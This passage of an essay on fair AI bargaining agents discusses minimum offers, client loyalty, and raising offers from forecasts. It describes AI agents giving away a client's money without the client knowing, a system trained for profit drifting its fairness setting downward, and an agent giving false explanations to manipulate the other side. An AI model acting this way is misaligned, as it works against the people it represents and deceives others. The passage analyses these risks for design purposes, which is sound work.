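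The designer can fix this example by making the bonus grow with the sum. More generally, the designer can give fairness enough weight that the agent never gains by shading its offers, or set a minimum offer. A minimum is easier to check, because an inspector can look for offers below it without knowing how the agent weighs its goals. But it can't adapt to cases the designer didn't foresee, such as a deal in which the responder does almost none of the work.

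### Spending a client's money

People who use a bargaining agent usually expect it to get them the best terms it can. Suppose a client can pay up to $50 for a product that costs the seller $30. An agent that aims for equal gains pays $40, while one that captures 84% of the surplus, as Liu and colleagues' buyer did on average, pays $33.20. The fair agent gives the seller $6.80 more of the client's money, perhaps without the client knowing. Lu and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues in which language-model agents overpaid in negotiations, so unrequested generosity is a practical concern.

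One reply is that loyalty to a client has limits. For example, we don't think a human agent should lie for a client. But that limit restricts the agent's methods, not the price it may seek, so an honest buyer could still hold out for $33.

A more convincing view is that the client should decide whether to guarantee the other side a minimum share. Many people would probably choose to leave the other side something, judging by how much people give in dictator games. A client who has knowingly agreed to a minimum has little reason to complain when the agent respects it. But some clients will refuse, and those who agree may lose money to competitors who don't. A rule that applies to every agent would remove this disadvantage.

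Fairness doesn't always cost the client money. Shea and Yu's seller earned $330 more per car than GPT-4, though mainly because GPT-4 bargained so weakly. The objection is also much weaker when a company builds an agent to make offers on the company's behalf, because the company is deciding how to spend its own money.

### Using the forecast only to raise offers

A fair-minded agent can still use a forecast to avoid failed deals. It could first decide what share, r, is fair to offer, without looking at the forecast. It would then raise the offer if the forecast shows that the person would probably refuse r, but would not lower it if the person would accept less. If s is the offer based on the forecast alone, the agent offers the larger of r and s.

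Suppose the proposer has done most of the work, and a fair share for the responder is 35%. Three responders will refuse anything below 10%, 30% and 45% respectively. If both agents know these limits, an agent that values a fair division offers 35%, 35% and 45%, while a selfish agent offers 10%, 30% and 45%. Both agents complete all three deals, but the responders get an average of 38% from the first agent and 28% from the second.

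Under this rule, the agent's lowest possible offer is the fair share, r, instead of a bare minimum. If people's limits fall or they can no longer refuse, the agent offers r. If the agent underestimates someone's limit, that person may still refuse, but the offer won't be below r.

Strict people still get more than lenient ones, so someone who knows the rule could hold out for a larger share. The designer could have the agent stop raising offers at half the sum and accept that a few deals will fail. The agent could also explain its offer before raising it. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), language-model agents accepted splits of 6 to 4 mainly when the proposal was both respectful and well explained. People may react differently. The explanation would also have to be true, or the agent would be manipulating the responder.

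The designer also has to keep the fair share, r, out of the agent's control. If training rewards the whole system for profit and can change how the system calculates r, its value may drift down toward the predicted limits.
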